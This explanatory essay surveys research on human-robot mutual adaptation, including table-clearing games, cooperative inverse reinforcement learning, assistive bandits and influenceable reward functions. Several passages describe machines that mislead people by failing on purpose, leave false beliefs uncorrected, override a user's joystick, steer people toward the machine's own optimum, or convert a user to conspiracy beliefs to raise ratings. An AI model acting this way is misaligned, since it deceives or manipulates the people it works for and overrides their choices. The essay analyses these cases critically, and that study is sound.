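Nikolaidis gives several reasons for not relying on speech. Factories are often too noisy for it, and somebody has to give the robot a suitable sentence for every human action. A robot that talks can also lead people to overestimate its physical abilities, which its failures were meant to correct. He suggests that in a repeated task, letting people watch the robot fail may sometimes be better than trying to change their minds while they work. If the person carrying the table saw the robot miss the exit once, she might turn the table the other way next time without being asked.

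## People who learn compared with people as a fixed source of reward

Teaching a person about the robot, whether by failing or by speaking, makes sense only if the robot knows a better way to do the task. Nikolaidis designed his earlier robots on the opposite assumption, that the person knows best and the robot should find out what she wants. In his thesis, he treats both as cases of one general problem.

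### One formula for both kinds of robot

A person and a robot work together for T steps. At step t the world is in state x_t, the robot takes action a_t^R and the person takes action a_t^H. The robot has a reward function R^R and the person has R^H. The robot looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises

E[ Σ R^R(x_t, a_t^R, a_t^H) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

E is the expected value, averaged over what the person might do. Because the robot doesn't control her actions, it has to predict them and can't just compute the best pair of policies. Nikolaidis lists several reasons this is hard. The robot may not know R^H, and even if it does, she may not act rationally. Computing all the equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither player would want to change alone) usually takes too long. There may also be several equilibria even when both players want the same thing, and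 the robot can't tell which one she expects.

He therefore makes simplifying assumptions. In what he calls the leader-follower case, R^R equals R^H but the robot doesn't know R^H. This suits factory work in which the tolerances are fixed but the mechanic can decide most of the details. For this case, Nikolaidis and Julie Shah developed a method called cross-training, borrowed from human teams. The person and the robot practise in a virtual environment. They first do their own jobs, so that the robot can learn how she acts, and then swap roles, so that she can show it what she wants it to do. Cross-training improved measures of how smoothly the team worked and increased people's trust in the robot.

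Learning each person's preferences from scratch takes many practice rounds when the task is complicated. In pilot studies, however, people used only a few main strategies, even when a task allowed a very large number of sequences. Nikolaidis and his co-authors used a clustering algorithm to sort people into types and then learned a reward function for each type. The robot then only had to work out a new partner's type. In an experiment on a hand-finishing task, participants found that this robot anticipated their actions. When the task required complex robot positions, they also finished faster than when they specified the robot's actions manually.

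The other case is the equal partnership, in which the robot has information that the person lacks. R^R then differs from R^H, and Nikolaidis argues that the robot should maximise its own reward function while taking into account how its actions will change the person's. The 2016 model and the table-clearing model both belong to this case. In his research summary, Nikolaidis adds that the table-clearing model drops the assumption that R^H is static. In that model, R^H represents the payoffs the person expects, so it can differ from R^R even though both players receive identical payoffs.

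### When the person knows and the robot learns

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the knowledge to the person instead of the robot. A fixed parameter θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ, the robot doesn't, and both receive the payoff that θ determines. They propose this game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an autonomous system to act on people's values. Nikolaidis and his co-authors present their paper as robotics.

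In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and she would make two of them if she acted as though she were alone. A robot that assumed she was acting this way, and had started with every θ equally likely, would put θ at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, for a total worth 46.92. If she instead made one of each, and the robot understood that she was teaching it, it would make 50 of each, for a total worth 51. (These figures are calculated from their payoffs.) She gives up 0.02 on her own items to teach the robot something worth about 4. The robot makes the same kind of trade when it reaches for a bottle it can't lift.

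Nikolaidis and colleagues note that their model reverses the roles, since the person learns the robot's reward. They also point out that nobody had yet tested the 2016 game with human participants.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much faster way to solve the game that also doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. In their larger examples, the simulated person still taught, and the robot did better by treating her actions as teaching. But their method depends on the person having full information, so it doesn't apply to someone who is still learning.

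### What she believes and what she wants

The reversal is only partial. The robot in the 2016 game lacks a fact about what the person wants, whereas the person in the table-clearing game lacks facts about bins and motors. The phrase "human reward function" covers both the person's wants and their beliefs about such facts, and the believed payoff r^H(i, j) combines the two in one number.

Decision theory usually separates how likely a person thinks an outcome is from how much she wants it. The value of an action is the probability of each possible outcome times how much she wants that outcome, added up over all the outcomes. If a lift fails, she can learn that she overestimated the probability of a full bottle reaching the bin, but not that she wants the wrong thing.

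The case for a robot that follows its own payoff matrix is that the robot has the right objective and the person chooses differently only because she doesn't know something, so telling her will help her. In the experiment, the robot had the right objective because the experimenter told participants to get as many objects as possible into the bins, but at home a person may care about other things too.

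Suppose emptying the bottle lowers her reward by 2 points each time, perhaps because she has a sore wrist, and the robot's matrix doesn't include this. Once she knows the right responses, "pick up both" is worth 2 to her and "pick up closest" is worth 3. The table gives the expected totals over three rounds, again assuming that α is 0.9 and that the robot can't observe whether she has learned.

| Robot's plan | Total by the robot's matrix | Total to her |
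|---|---|---|
| Stay idle every round | 6 | 6 |
| Closest bottle every round | 6.78 | 6.78 |
| Both bottles every round | 7.56 | 3.78 |

The robot chooses the plan that is worst for her, and her actions can't reveal this because she chooses only the column. Once the robot has reached for both bottles, she gets 2 for emptying one and 0 for leaving it full, so she empties it. The robot then marks the row as learned and continues. If the cost were 5, she would leave the bottle full, and the robot would treat her refusal as a failure to learn.

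In this example she believes nothing false about the robot. Her ignorance did change her choice, but removing it left her worse off. If the robot had thought she couldn't learn, it would have stayed idle and she would have had 6 points. If she were acting alone, a true belief about her options couldn't lower her expected payoff, because she would choose at least as well with it as without it. In a game, the other player may change its action once she knows, which can leave her worse off.

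The obvious remedy is to subtract the 2 points in the robot's matrix, so that the model chooses the closest bottle, but somebody has to know about her wrist to do that. The robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is designed to find out such things, but it would learn little from watching her here. It could infer only that her wrist takes away less than 4 points, because she still empties the bottle.

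### When hiding a fact pays

If the robot always receives the same payoff as the person, it gains nothing by misleading her. In any row, she picks the highest payoff if she knows the true values, and false beliefs can only lead her to an equal or lower one. The robot may decide that teaching her would sacrifice too much reward, but it would never be worse off for informing her if it could do so without losing reward.

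This argument assumes that the person makes good use of what she learns. In the wine glass simulation, the robot and its partner had the same goal, but the robot still did better by misleading her, which it did by failing with the bottles. She had only a general level of trust in the robot, so it couldn't lower her trust for the glass alone.

The argument also fails when the goals differ. In the case where emptying the bottle lowers her score by 5 and the robot's score still depends only on objects, she leaves the bottle full if she knows the facts, and the robot scores 0. But if she wrongly believes that a failed lift will damage the robot, an outcome worth −3 to her, she empties the bottle to prevent it. She then scores −1 and the robot scores 4, so the robot has a reason not to correct her mistake.

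A machine can also steer someone who sees her own payoffs correctly. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people move a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The height of the bar was the person's cost, which depended on both her action and the action of a machine with a different cost. She could see the bar but not the machine's action. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants.

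In the first, the machine kept adjusting its action to improve its own outcome. The faster it adjusted, the better the person's outcome, because she was in effect moving first and the machine was following. In the second, the machine estimated how she responded to it and chose the rule that was best for itself given that estimate, which again favoured her.

In the third experiment, by contrast, the machine's action was a multiple of the person's. After each pair of trials with slightly different multiples, the machine moved towards whichever had given it the better result. People still chose well, given the rule they faced, but the machine changed the rule until the outcome was close to its own optimum and worse for them. It did this without estimating what they wanted. The task was abstract, and people might have caught on sooner if they could have seen the machine's actions, as they can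 with a robot arm. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a person's adaptation as evidence that the machine is helping her.

### Robots that give way

Nikolaidis's work on mutual adaptation is a partial reply, because the robot gives way to people who insist, as it did in the table-carrying task. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues tested the same idea in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick but the robot decides whether to follow her commands.

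The 51 participants each cleared two bottles off a table three times. Each began by choosing which bottle the robot should grab first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal, worth 11 points instead of 10. One version of the robot always went for the better bottle, whatever the person did. Another always helped the person towards the bottle they seemed to want. The mutually adaptive version estimated both the person's goal and their willingness to change it.

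The robot that always overrode the person necessarily performed best, since it reached the better bottle every time. With the mutually adaptive robot, 9 of 16 participants (56%) steered to the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 participants whose robot always followed them ever changed goals. Participants trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than the overriding one (p = 0.010), rating it 3.94 out of 5. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the robot that always followed.

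The loss of trust is plausible, but the comparison has a flaw. The researchers told participants in the two adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the group whose robot ignored the joystick, and people who hadn't heard it might well have thought the robot was broken.

The robot gives way because disagreement lowers its reward, and its model doesn't include the possibility that the person is right. Since only the robot moves the arm, a robot rewarded solely for the task would ignore the joystick, as Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore subtracted 0.32 points for each step on which the person and the robot appeared to have different goals. The better bottle is worth only 1 point more, so about three steps of disagreement cancel out the gain.

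Participants in this experiment had no reason to think they had chosen the wrong bottle. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the better one was whichever the participant hadn't chosen. This was meant to imitate a case in which, for example, one bottle is too heavy. However, 12 people gave up their choice at least once without seeing any such reason. A robot with the wrong objective could have led them away from their choice just as easily.

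A robot that gives way protects a person who insists, as long as it recognises that she is insisting. It offers less protection to someone who gives in easily, and how easily people give in seems to depend on the task. In another experiment in his thesis, Nikolaidis had people carry a table with a robot and then pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own strategy with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway, but only half of those who had adapted to the robot adapted again. A robot that assumed someone would adapt because she had done so before would often be wrong.

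### People who don't yet know what they want

Sometimes neither the person nor the robot knows the payoffs. A person trying out ways of arranging her desk may not know which she prefers until she has worked with each for a while. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell, Srinivasa et al., 2019) models a robot that helps someone like this. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. In each round the person asks for an option, and the robot chooses either that one or another. She then sees the reward, but the robot sees only what she asks for next.

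A robot that assumes a person already knows what she wants can do harm. For example, the robot might always pick the option she has requested most often. If she has bad luck with the best option early on and asks for another, the robot may settle on that one. She then gets no more evidence about the best option and keeps asking for the worse one, which reinforces the robot's mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can stay stuck like this forever.

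They also ran simulations with four options over 50 rounds, in which each choice earned 0 or 1. One simulated person usually asked for the option that had done best so far. A robot with the right model of how she learned raised her total by 2.1 points, whereas one that assumed she already knew the best option lowered it by 4.0. A robot that ignored learning was worse than no help for four of the five learning strategies they tried.

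The best learners were not always the easiest people to help. A person who repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure does badly alone, but the robot can infer from her next request whether her last choice was rewarded. With the robot's help, she did almost as well as the best strategy without help. All the people were simulated, and a robot with the wrong model of how a person learns sometimes made her worse off. The robot's value therefore depends on knowing how real people learn.

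The three models divide the knowledge differently:

| Model | Who knows the payoffs at the start | Who learns them |
|---|---|---|
| Table clearing, Nikolaidis and colleagues | The robot | The person, by seeing what happens |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The person | The robot, by watching her |
| Assistive bandit, Chan and colleagues | Nobody | The person, from her rewards, and the robot, from her requests |

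In all three, the true payoffs stay the same throughout.

### When the robot can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption as well in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who rates further conspiracy theories at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him, because over three steps it loses 100 and gains 200.

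Bob's rewards follow the same pattern as those in the robot's lesson, with a loss in the first round and gains afterwards. But the influence on Bob changes the standard by which he judges it, while the table-clearing game is scored by the number of objects in the bins, whatever the person believes. Carroll and colleagues call a fixed objective like this a privileged reward. They see nothing wrong with it if the designer has picked the right reward function, but consider this hard to do in complex settings. They also note that the same mathematics can describe a situation in which the influence seems desirable, so the equations alone may not show whether a system is teaching or manipulating.

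They compare eight ways of scoring such a system, including the privileged reward, and find problems with all of them. Scoring it by the person's final preferences leaves the system free to change them. Scoring it by her initial preferences can keep her in something she has come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet. He would hate the life once he had it, but the system would keep encouraging him to live it.

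Carroll and colleagues use a single variable for a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, much as the 2017 model uses a single number for both what a person expects and what she wants. They agree that calling a changed belief a changed reward function would be strange, but point out that existing methods for learning rewards from people mix the two. Even if a method separated them, someone would still have to decide whose beliefs to use. For example, scoring the system by correct beliefs would stop it from raising its score by deceiving the person.

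They connect their work to AI alignment themselves, arguing that current training methods can reward systems for influencing their users. Two papers from 2026 take up the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a standard based only on satisfying people's preferences can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* argues that alignment methods build in fixed preferences, either by adopting one set of values as a permanent target or by personalising a system to what its user seems to want now.

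One of the eight proposals would help the person with the sore wrist. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing only plans that are at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. The same test can be applied to the robot's count of objects and her own payoffs. Reaching for both bottles fails because it gives her 3.78 points, while an idle robot would give her 6. Going for the closest bottle passes, with 6.78 by both measures. The test is too cautious in many settings, including Bob's, where doing nothing is the only plan that passes.
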